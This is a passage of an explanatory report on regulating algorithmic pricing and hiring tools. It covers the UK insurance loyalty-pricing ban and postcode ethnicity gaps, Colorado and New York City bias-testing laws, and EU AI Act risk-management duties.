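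British home and car insurers also predicted which customers would renew without shopping around. They attracted new customers with low prices and then raised the price at each renewal, a practice known as *price walking*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial companies in Britain, concluded that insurers used complex and opaque techniques to find customers who were likely to renew and could be charged higher margins.

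In a hypothetical example, two customers each cost an insurer £200 a year in claims and expenses. The insurer can offer each a renewal at £220 or £280. Its expected profit on each customer is the chance that the customer renews at the offered price, multiplied by the margin of £20 or £80.

| | Renews at £220 | Expected profit at £220 | Renews at £280 | Expected profit at £280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
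| Customer who compares prices | 80% | £16 | 15% | £12 |
| Customer who rarely compares prices | 95% | £19 | 85% | £68 |

The insurer earns most by charging the first customer £220 and the second £280, although both cost the same to insure. A claims model predicts what a customer will cost, so prices move closer to that cost as the model improves. Improving a renewal model, which predicts how much a customer is willing to pay, instead lets the insurer charge loyal customers further above their cost. The usual defence of accurate pricing, that it stops careful customers from paying for costly ones, therefore does not apply to price walking.

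Machine learning could make such predictions easier. *Creating ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence and big data analytics customers* (Mullins, Holland and Cunneen, 2021) lists the exploitation of customers' inertia and lack of knowledge among the ethical problems of AI in insurance.

In September 2018, the charity Citizens Advice complained to Britain's competition authority about the "loyalty penalty" in several markets. The complaint partly prompted the FCA to study home and car insurance, according to Oxera's *Which direction is the FCA walking on prices?*. The study's interim findings came out in 2019. Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices* reports that about six million customers were paying more because they did not shop around, and could have saved around £1.2 billion a year by paying the average premium for their risk.

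A third of the customers who paid high prices showed at least one sign of vulnerability. But Oxera's *GI pricing practices market study* stresses that there was no evidence that insurers' overall profits were excessive. This suggests that much of the money from loyal customers funded cheap offers for new ones. People who switched every year benefited from price walking, though switching took them time.

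Since 1 January 2022, the FCA has banned insurers from offering a renewing customer a higher price than they would offer her as a new customer. They can still charge her more if her risk rises. The FCA also required insurers to make automatic renewal easier to cancel.

### What the loyalty ban changed

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, assessed the ban for the FCA. They collected records for about a tenth of customers at 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, from 2019 to early 2024. Average prices were:

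| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £177 | £222 |
| Home, existing customers | £272 | £272 |
| Motor, new customers | £458 | £569 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437 | £460 |

Before the ban, existing home insurance customers paid £95 more than new ones. The gap then fell to £49, almost entirely because new customers paid more. In motor insurance, new customers already paid £21 more than existing ones, and that gap grew to £109. Chan and colleagues still count the motor result as a success because long-standing customers are cheaper to insure, so they had been overpaying even though they paid slightly less than new customers. Insurers' expected margins still rose the longer a customer had stayed, but much less steeply.

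These averages cannot show the ban's effect, because the pandemic and then high inflation also moved prices. Chan and colleagues therefore compared groups of policies on which insurers had practised price walking heavily with groups on which they had done little or none. If the ban lowered prices, those in the heavily affected groups should have fallen relative to the others. They estimate that the ban cut the average motor premium by £6.63, with a plausible range of £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years that would save British motorists about £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3 billion. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance.

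The FCA had predicted savings of £4.2 billion, including £2.5 billion for motor customers. The motor estimate is about two-thirds of that £2.5 billion, and savings on home insurance remain unproven. The average saving is only a little over 1% of a typical motor premium. The ban mostly moved costs between customers.

Nobody knows whether this transfer helped poorer people, because the records did not include customers' incomes. Chan and colleagues note that the winners could be vulnerable people who struggled to shop around or wealthy people who didn't bother. The losers could be experienced bargain hunters or people on tight budgets who had depended on introductory offers.

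Insurers also bore costs. In a voluntary survey, small firms reported average ongoing compliance costs of £0.8 million, compared with a forecast of £0.3 million. Large firms reported £1.2 million, compared with a forecast of £0.7 million. Only nine home insurers and six motor insurers answered, and those with high costs may have been more likely to reply.

Some insurers may also have found ways around the rule. In *brand cycling*, an insurer launches a brand at a low price, waits until it has many customers and then raises the price for everyone. It can then attract bargain hunters with another brand. New and renewing customers of each brand pay the same, as the rule requires, but people who stay with an older brand end up paying more. The number of basic "essentials" car policies has almost tripled since the ban, according to GoCompare. Chan and colleagues could not tell whether this reflects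 avoidance or demand for cheaper cover during high inflation. Most of the breaches that FCA supervisors found were technical errors.

### The ethnicity gap between postcodes

In March 2022, Citizens Advice examined car insurance and ethnicity in *Discriminatory pricing* (Hann, Lynn and colleagues), which the charity describes as exploratory research. The first of its two parts used information from more than 18,000 people who had sought help with debt. People of colour reported paying £250 a year more for car insurance than white people.

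In the second part, researchers requested quotes for invented drivers. The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice* describes 649 requests, which used six personas in eight English postcodes and kept most details the same, including the car, the job and the absence of past claims. Quotes were at least £280 higher in postcodes where most residents belonged to ethnic minorities. Citizens Advice concluded that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not explain the difference, which it called an "ethnicity penalty".

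The ABI replied that insurers never use ethnicity and that two people in the same postcode who differ only in ethnicity pay the same premium (Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance ethnicity penalty*). This addresses direct discrimination, but Citizens Advice had argued only that postcode pricing might be indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act (Citizens Advice's *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance*). The charity had itself said that everyone in the affected postcodes pays the higher price.

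Citizens Advice had only eight postcodes and no claims data, so it could not show whether the higher prices matched higher costs. The FCA was able to do so in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, a study of 6.1 million policies by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues that it published in December 2025. Insurers told the FCA that they do not collect data on ethnicity, so the researchers used the census to find the share of ethnic-minority residents in each policyholder's neighbourhood.

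They first confirmed that premiums rise with that share. They then used a regression to control for the insurer's own estimate of the customer's claims costs, along with age, type of policy, and whether the area was urban or rural. This left a much smaller difference between each place and an otherwise similar area with only white residents:

| | Ethnic-minority residents | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
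|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Without these controls, the difference for Luton was almost £300, close to what Citizens Advice had found in its test quotes. The regulator largely confirmed the gap but disagreed with Citizens Advice about its cause. Barakov and colleagues suggest that the remaining £28 may reflect running costs, extra caution where insurers have little data, or risks missing from the insurers' estimates. That amount is small next to £300, but four times the average saving per motor policy that the FCA attributes to its loyalty ban.

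The result depends on whether the insurers' estimates of claims are fair. If insurers overestimated claims in areas with many ethnic-minority residents, a regression that controls for those estimates would hide the bias. Barakov and colleagues could not repeat the regression with the claims insurers actually paid, because 53% of those values were missing or zero. A simpler comparison gave some evidence against this bias. Insurers' estimates exceeded actual claims everywhere, but by a smaller proportion in areas with more ethnic-minority residents. If insurers were exaggerating the risk in those areas, the proportion should have been larger there.

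This is good evidence that higher costs account for most of the gap. It does not settle whether postcode pricing is indirect discrimination, which depends partly on whether insurers have a less discriminatory alternative. Barakov and colleagues did not look for one or study why claims cost more in these areas. They recommended no restriction on postcode pricing. Insurers must still monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results and, if so, take appropriate action.

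### Why the authorities treated these practices differently

All three practices relied on accurate predictions, so accuracy cannot explain why authorities banned two of them. The FCA's treatment of loyalty and postcodes follows the principle that prices should reflect the cost of serving a customer. Price walking charged different amounts to people with the same expected costs. Postcode prices mostly reflect those costs, apart from the small unexplained difference.

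Pricing by sex accurately reflected risk, but EU legislators banned it because they had decided that men and women should pay the same. They made no such decision about age, which insurers also use directly. British drivers aged 17 to 24 pay an average of £1,019, and insurers may charge them more than older drivers if they can show that the difference reflects risk. This may be justified because most people are young drivers for a few years and then benefit from lower prices, whereas a man charged more for his sex would usually pay more throughout his life. That argument would not justify annuity payments that differ permanently by the buyer's age, but few people oppose those because an older buyer can expect fewer years of income.

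Insurers entered sex into their formulas, but ethnicity affects prices only through where people live. This is the main difference between the two, and it matters in law because insurers can justify indirect discrimination. It matters less to a careful driver in Luton, who pays for her neighbours' claims and may have no more choice about where she lives than about her sex. Like Kiviat's respondents, she could object to being lumped together with other people even if the prediction is accurate.

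A ban on postcode pricing would help her, but it would raise prices for drivers in cheaper areas, some of whom are also poor or from ethnic minorities. It would also cut premiums for Luton's white residents, who are the majority there according to the FCA's figures. A narrower remedy would require insurers to search for less discriminatory alternatives. They could begin with the same public census data the FCA used, without asking customers about their ethnicity.

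## Laws that require bias tests in Colorado and New York City

The FCA did its own study of ethnicity and British car insurance prices, but laws passed in Colorado and New York City in 2021 make companies do the testing. Colorado's law covers insurers, which answer to the state's insurance regulator. New York City's law covers employers that screen job applicants with software, and it requires them to publish their results. Getting usable tests has been difficult under both laws, because Colorado went years without deciding which tests insurers must run, and New York City lets employers decide whether the law applies to them.

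### Colorado's rules for insurers

Colorado's SB 21-169 covers consumer data, such as credit scores, that insurers obtain to supplement traditional underwriting. Insurers may not use this data, or models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The Colorado Division of Insurance must turn that ban into specific duties. It adopted governance rules in September 2023 and published a draft rule on testing six days later, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023).

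The governance rules at first applied only to life insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extends them to private car insurance and health plans. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) notes that the change took effect on 15 October 2025, and that car and health insurers have had to show evidence of compliance on request since 1 July 2026.

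An insurer must document its principles for designing, developing, using and monitoring its data and models. Life insurers' annual reports are also supposed to describe their statistical tests for unfair discrimination. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.001* explains that an insurer that uses none of this data must attest to that.

These duties give the regulator a starting point, because an insurer that has never listed the data it buys cannot check that data for bias. But an insurer could keep perfect records of a model whose results differ widely by race. Only a test of those results would reveal the difference, and Colorado has struggled to choose one.

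Colorado's 2023 draft testing rule covered only life insurers. The Division of Insurance had still not adopted a testing rule when the insurers' first test descriptions came due, and insurers asked what to report (Colorado Division of Insurance, *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*). The Division waived the descriptions for the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, according to ResourcePro's *The Colorado Division of Insurance Suspends Certain Data Testing Requirements*. For those two years, insurers had no official testing method and no official limit on the size of a racial gap.

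### Estimating race from a name and address

Insurers generally don't record their customers' race, so a test for racial bias has to estimate it. In its draft rule, the Colorado Division of Insurance names a method from the RAND Corporation called *Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding*, or BIFSG. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts the estimate for her first name and neighbourhood.

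The adjustment uses *Bayes' rule*, which describes how new evidence should change a probability. With only two groups, the rule is easiest to follow in odds:

new odds = old odds × (how common the evidence is in group 1 / how common it is in group 2)

Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The odds that she is Black start at 40 to 60, or 2/3. Her first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in her neighbourhood. The new odds are:

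2/3 × 2 × 3 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 80%. If she moved to a neighbourhood where white people are four times as likely to live as Black people, the odds would become 2/3 × 2 × 1/4 = 1/3, and the probability would fall to 25%. The method would then treat her as probably white, although only her address had changed.

With more than two groups, an analyst does the same calculation for each race and scales the results so that they add up to 100%:

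P(race | surname, first name, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

Multiplying the terms like this assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. If Black people with certain first names tend to live in certain areas, the method partly counts the same evidence twice.

A bias test compares averages for large groups, so it can tolerate some mistakes about individuals, but those mistakes do not simply cancel out. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants and approves 70% of the Black applicants and 80% of the white ones, and the method assigns 200 people from each group to the other.

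| | True figures | Estimated, random mistakes | Estimated, mistakes linked to neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 70% | 72% | 64% |
| White applicants approved | 80% | 78% | 86% |
| Gap | 10 points | 6 points | 22 points |

If the mistakes are random, the people labelled Black are 80% Black and 20% white, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 80%, or 72%. The rate for people labelled white falls to 78%, so the measured gap is 6 points instead of 10, a 40% reduction. A regulator that investigated only gaps of five points or more would miss an insurer with a true gap of eight points, because the test would show 4.8.

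The last column shows that labelling mistakes can also exaggerate a gap. The 200 Black applicants labelled white live in wealthy, mostly white areas, and the insurer approves 90% of them, compared with 65% of the other Black applicants. The 200 white applicants labelled Black live in poorer areas, and the insurer approves 60% of them, compared with 85% of the other white applicants. The test more than doubles the gap because it counts Black applicants with a high approval rate as white and white applicants with a low approval rate as Black.

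These figures are invented, and the second pattern is deliberately extreme. They show why a regulator needs both a threshold and information about how often the method is wrong and about whom. Asking a sample of applicants for their race and comparing their answers with the estimates would be one way to get that information.

### The impact ratio in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a *bias audit*, an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes a test for disparate impact, and the city has specified which statistic to use. Employers have had to comply since July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties for employers that use a covered tool for hiring or promotion: they must have it audited every year, post a summary of the results on a website, and notify candidates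 that they will use it. Penalties go up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates a *selection rate* for each group, which is the share of its members whom the tool moves forward. If a tool gives scores instead of making selections, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The *impact ratio* is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. It works like the adverse impact ratio in lending.

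Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 250 | 120 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Hispanic | 150 | 57 | 38% | 0.76 |

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible disparate impact. The ratio for Hispanic applicants is 38 / 50, or 0.76, which is below this threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could keep using the tool once it had published the figure, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

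### What the audit leaves out

The impact ratio does not measure whether a tool picks good employees. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 for every group. The ratio also does not compare how often the tool makes errors in each group, such as rejecting qualified people. The measures in Amsterdam conflicted on such errors.

A ratio of selection rates can also make a difference look small when most people pass. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the women's ratio is 0.92, well above four-fifths, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

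Auditors have to report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. De Zwart worried about such combinations in Amsterdam. But the law doesn't require auditors to test for bias by age or disability, and they may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This rule is statistically reasonable, because ratios for tiny groups are unreliable. In the audits examined by *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, auditors used the rule to leave out 20% of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups.

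Employers that use the same vendor's tool can pool their data for an audit, so a pooled ratio of 0.9 could include one employer whose own ratio is 0.7. The rules also let an audit exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, if it discloses the choice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Companies that sell audits have also noticed gaps. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe software they built to help employers comply. The problems they met included the choice of demographic groups, the impact ratio and the reliability of the data.

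### A search for audits at 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. They acted like job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

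| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Students described the search as frustrating, and they typically clicked through 17 to 19 pages in the searches that failed. Some employers put the information in their website's footer and others in a list of frequently asked questions. None of the audits explained its figures well enough for a job seeker to act on them.

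The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers such as restaurants or warehouses. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants. The study dates from the law's first months, and more employers may have posted audits since.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

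The study does not claim that the low count reflects widespread disobedience. An employer might have posted nothing because it used no such tool, which is lawful. It might have used one without knowing about the law, been waiting for an auditor, or decided that the law did not cover its tool. It might have paid for an audit and kept the results private, or posted them where the students did not look. An outsider can't distinguish between these cases, and nobody knows how many employers the law covers. The researchers can therefore count employers that visibly comply but not employers that break the law, a problem they call *null compliance*.

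Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool. Under New York City's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including conclusions reached by people.

Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring software. The first bases 40% of its decision on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30%, the interview 35% and the work sample 35%, so it doesn't, even though a low score could still lead it to reject an applicant. The applicant cannot see the weights, and there is no procedure for challenging the employer's decision that it is exempt.

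Employers have used the leeway in New York City's law to conclude that it does not apply to them. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes an adviser as saying that several clients put their audits aside after the city published the final definition in April 2023, because they considered people sufficiently involved in their decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the Cornell researchers' emails, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. Many of them may be right. An employer that reduces a tool's influence to stay outside the law may be doing what some of the law's supporters wanted.

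Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results.

Employers have a financial reason to withhold audits with low ratios. At $1,500 a day, a year without an audit costs at most $547,500 for a single violation, while publishing a low ratio could give evidence to people suing for discrimination, and those lawsuits can cost far more. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If 20 of the other 60 publish and none of the 40 do, every published audit will look fair. The researchers could not prove that this had happened, but they found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below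 0.8 for two groups.

### The State Comptroller's review of enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, only three of 12 calls reached the right place. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that job seekers were content. Most of them would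 also have had no way of knowing that a tool had screened them or that its audit was missing.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. One company could account for several of these.

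Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits. The 32 companies came from these lists, so they had visibly tried to comply. The comparison is good evidence that the department checked audits poorly, but it does not show how many other employers should have published an audit and did not.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly and to consult the city's technology office about audits. But it refused to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals weaken its claim about the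 lack of evidence, because a department that relies on complaints that are hard to make is unlikely to see widespread violations even if they exist.

The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in early 2026. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his priorities. A better-staffed department could catch faults in published audits that it missed before. It would have more trouble with employers that publish nothing, because it would first have to establish how much weight each one gives its software.

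### The general AI law that Colorado replaced

Colorado also passed a much broader AI law in 2024, SB 24-205. It covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in consequential decisions about people, such as those about jobs. The law would have required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it also called for annual impact assessments.

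Colorado's 2024 law was due to start on 30 June 2026 but never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new act "repeals and reenacts" the 2024 provisions with new requirements, according to the official summary (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*).

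Colorado's replacement for its AI Act requires companies to document and disclose their use of automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, and it gives consumers certain rights. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The attorney general must now write detailed rules, which the old law left optional (Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*).

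Colorado has moved from requiring companies to look for discrimination to requiring them to tell people about automated decisions. A rejected job applicant may more easily learn that software influenced the decision, but the company has no general duty under this law to check whether its software rejects one group more often. Levy (2026), in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, describes a similar retreat in other states, where lawmakers are giving up broad attempts to hold developers responsible for bias and passing narrower laws instead.

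The repeal left the 2021 insurance law in place. The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, replaces provisions in title 6 of the state's statutes, and the insurance law is in title 10.

### How other insurance regulators examine AI

Most insurance regulators question insurers about their AI instead of prescribing a test. In 2023, the NAIC, the state regulators' association, published a model bulletin on how insurers should govern AI. Connecticut adopted a version in February 2024 that describes the documents examiners may request from insurers (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024). The state also added a requirement that insurers certify their compliance every year, according to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024).

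The NAIC has since been developing a standard set of questions for examiners, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states, including Colorado, Connecticut, California and Florida, joined a pilot that was due to run through September 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that some states used the questions in scheduled examinations and others sent them out separately. Regulators want to know what each AI system is for and what data it uses. The NAIC planned to consider a final version at its fall meeting.

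An insurer cannot pass the supplement and advertise the result, because it is not a law, a rating or a certificate. This makes it harder to turn into a checklist, since an examiner can follow up on a vague answer. But much then depends on the examiner's skill, and an unprepared reviewer can miss a lot, as New York City's experience with 32 published audits shows.

Connecticut now wants to go further. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on 4 December that insurers would have to test their AI systems repeatedly and have a way to halt unauthorised actions by them. Repeated testing could catch problems that a single test before launch would miss because they appear only in use, as happened in Amsterdam's pilot. But Connecticut will have to decide what the tests should measure and what result is good enough, the same question that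 has held up Colorado.

California is still deciding whether it needs new rules on insurers' use of AI. It has sent insurers a survey, with answers due on 30 December 2026, and will hold a public workshop on 15 December (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). New York State's Department of Financial Services proposed that insurers test models for fairness before using them (Bailey, *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers*), and issued the final version, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, on 11 July 2024.

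### Who can use the results

Colorado's design gives power to the regulator, which can demand documents and could compare insurers if they all ran the same test. Customers benefit only indirectly. A driver who suspects that her premium is unfair cannot look up her insurer's racial gap and has to rely on the Division to find it and act.

New York City's law gives job seekers little power in practice, although it was meant to help them avoid employers with biased tools. An applicant who finds an audit with a ratio of 0.76 for her group can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it. She also doesn't know whether a human recruiter would be worse, because no law requires employers to publish the same figures for their recruiters. If an audit is missing, the law doesn't let her sue the employer over it. Published ratios are more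 useful to researchers and to lawyers bringing discrimination cases, which is why employers hesitate to publish them.

*Null Compliance* recommends that the city cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the score. It also recommends that the city collect all audits in one place, set a minimum ratio and make employers report on their human decisions. A minimum ratio would give the audits consequences, but it would also give employers more reason to hide bad results unless the city first covered all of these tools.

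A simple way to improve New York City's law would be to borrow Colorado's attestation requirement. A Colorado insurer that considers itself outside the rules has to say so in writing, while a New York employer can say nothing. If employers had to file a short statement explaining why their software was exempt, the city would have a list of claims to check, and researchers could begin to estimate how many employers broke the law.

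There is little evidence that either law has improved outcomes. The Cornell researchers concluded that nobody could tell whether New York City's law had reduced discrimination, because employers who disclose nothing hide both their tools and any change in the results. In Colorado, insurers' annual reports might have shown whether racial gaps were narrowing, but the Division waived that part of the reports for two years. Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers, the insurers' trade association, found it "difficult to discern any consumer benefits" from the data collection and testing in Colorado's draft (InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*). His doubt is not evidence that testing fails, because his members would bear the costs and nobody had yet run the test.

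The clearest change in behaviour the Cornell researchers found was at one company, which told them it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. This removed any software bias from those decisions, but whether applicants were treated more fairly depends on how biased the company's human recruiters were, which the law did not require it to measure.

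## The EU AI Act and the use of technical standards to judge acceptable risk

Colorado's insurance regulator still has to decide how large a racial gap is too large. The European Union's AI Act leaves many such decisions to the companies that build AI systems and the committees that write technical standards. The Act became law in 2024, but its duties for systems that help decide on loans, jobs or welfare do not apply until 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

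If a software company builds a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay and sells it to a bank, the Act calls the company the *provider* and the bank the *deployer*. It places most of the duties on the provider. A bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

### Why the model counts as high-risk

The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, and applies its strictest requirements to *high-risk* systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, gives the example of credit scoring that denies someone a loan. A provider can sometimes argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow clerical task. That exception does not apply to systems that profile people, such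 as creditworthiness models.

Annex III also covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. A company that sells a pricing model to a life insurer therefore has the same duties as the one selling the credit model. The Act does not specify which facts insurers may use, so the ban on pricing by sex still comes from the older equality directive. Car and home insurance are not on the list, so an insurer that priced car cover by credit score or postcode would have none of these duties, although discrimination and privacy laws would still apply. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably be high-risk if the city built it today, because the list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits.

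### What the provider has to do

Article 9 requires the company to manage risks throughout the model's life. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce each risk through design as far as "technically feasible", control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give the bank the information it needs to use the model properly. It must also test the model against measures and thresholds set in advance, which the Act leaves the company to choose.

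These duties cover only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. They do not address the objection Hans de Zwart made in Amsterdam, that a government should not build such a system at all.

The data used to train and test the model must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them. To find an ethnic bias, it may need data on ethnicity, which European privacy law normally forbids companies to process. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "digital omnibus", allows the company to use such data if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do. The company must restrict access to the data, share it with nobody else and delete it once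 it has corrected the bias.

The omnibus extended this permission to deployers, so the bank could test the model on its own applicants. But a bank that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity still has no data for the test. The ban on sharing also makes it hard for outside researchers to repeat the provider's analysis.

The company must design the model so that people can oversee it. A loan officer must be able to understand its limits, watch for her own tendency to trust it too much, and override it. The bank must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority.

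Before it sells the model, the company must write technical documentation that describes the design, data, test results and risk management. It must keep these files for ten years and show them to the authorities on request. Loan applicants cannot demand to see them, though the Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of some decisions.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Some risk will remain after these measures. Article 9 requires this *residual risk* to be "judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges it or setting a limit.

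Suppose the company tests its model on 50,000 people who would have repaid a loan, of whom 10,000 belong to ethnic minorities. It counts how many the model would wrongly refuse:

| | Minority applicants wrongly refused | Other applicants wrongly refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 900 (9.0%) | 2,000 (5.0%) | 4.0 points |
| After the company redesigns the model | 750 (7.5%) | 2,000 (5.0%) | 2.5 points |
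| After loan officers also review borderline refusals | 650 (6.5%) | 1,800 (4.5%) | 2.0 points |

The company has halved the gap, but a creditworthy minority applicant is still 1.44 times as likely to be refused. Another redesign would prevent 100 more wrongful refusals of minority applicants, but it would also approve 60 more borrowers who default, at a cost of €5,000 each. That is €300,000 in total, or €3,000 for each wrongful refusal avoided.

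The redesign is technically feasible, so a strict reading of Article 9 requires the company to carry it out. A looser reading allows the company to weigh the loss of accuracy, since the Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticised as unworkable an early draft that required companies to reduce risk "as far as possible". They preferred amendments from the European Parliament that would have introduced reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits, and they wanted regulators and affected people to have a say in what counts as acceptable. The final text contains no cost-benefit test, and Article 9 does not require the company to consult loan applicants.

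In practice, the company providing an AI system is the first to judge whether it complies. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve an outside assessor. The provider of a credit model, for example, checks its own model, signs a declaration that it complies and puts the European CE mark on it.

A public authority may disagree later. For a model that a bank uses, this will normally be the country's financial supervisor. It can demand the documentation and order changes. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 82 also covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then require the company or the bank to remove that risk. Legislators evidently expected some technically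 compliant systems to be unacceptable. But the authority must first discover the problem, and by then the bank may have been using the model for years.

### How Europe makes a harmonised standard

A company that wants more certainty before it launches can follow a *harmonised standard*, a European technical standard that the EU has officially listed as a way to meet a particular law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the procedure in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

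1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations for standards on specified parts of the law. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
2. A joint committee of experts, JTC 21, drafts the text by consensus. Seven Commission officials follow its work and explain the law, but they cannot vote and do not draft.
3. Anyone may comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies vote on it.
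4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard fulfils the request and offers the protection the law requires.
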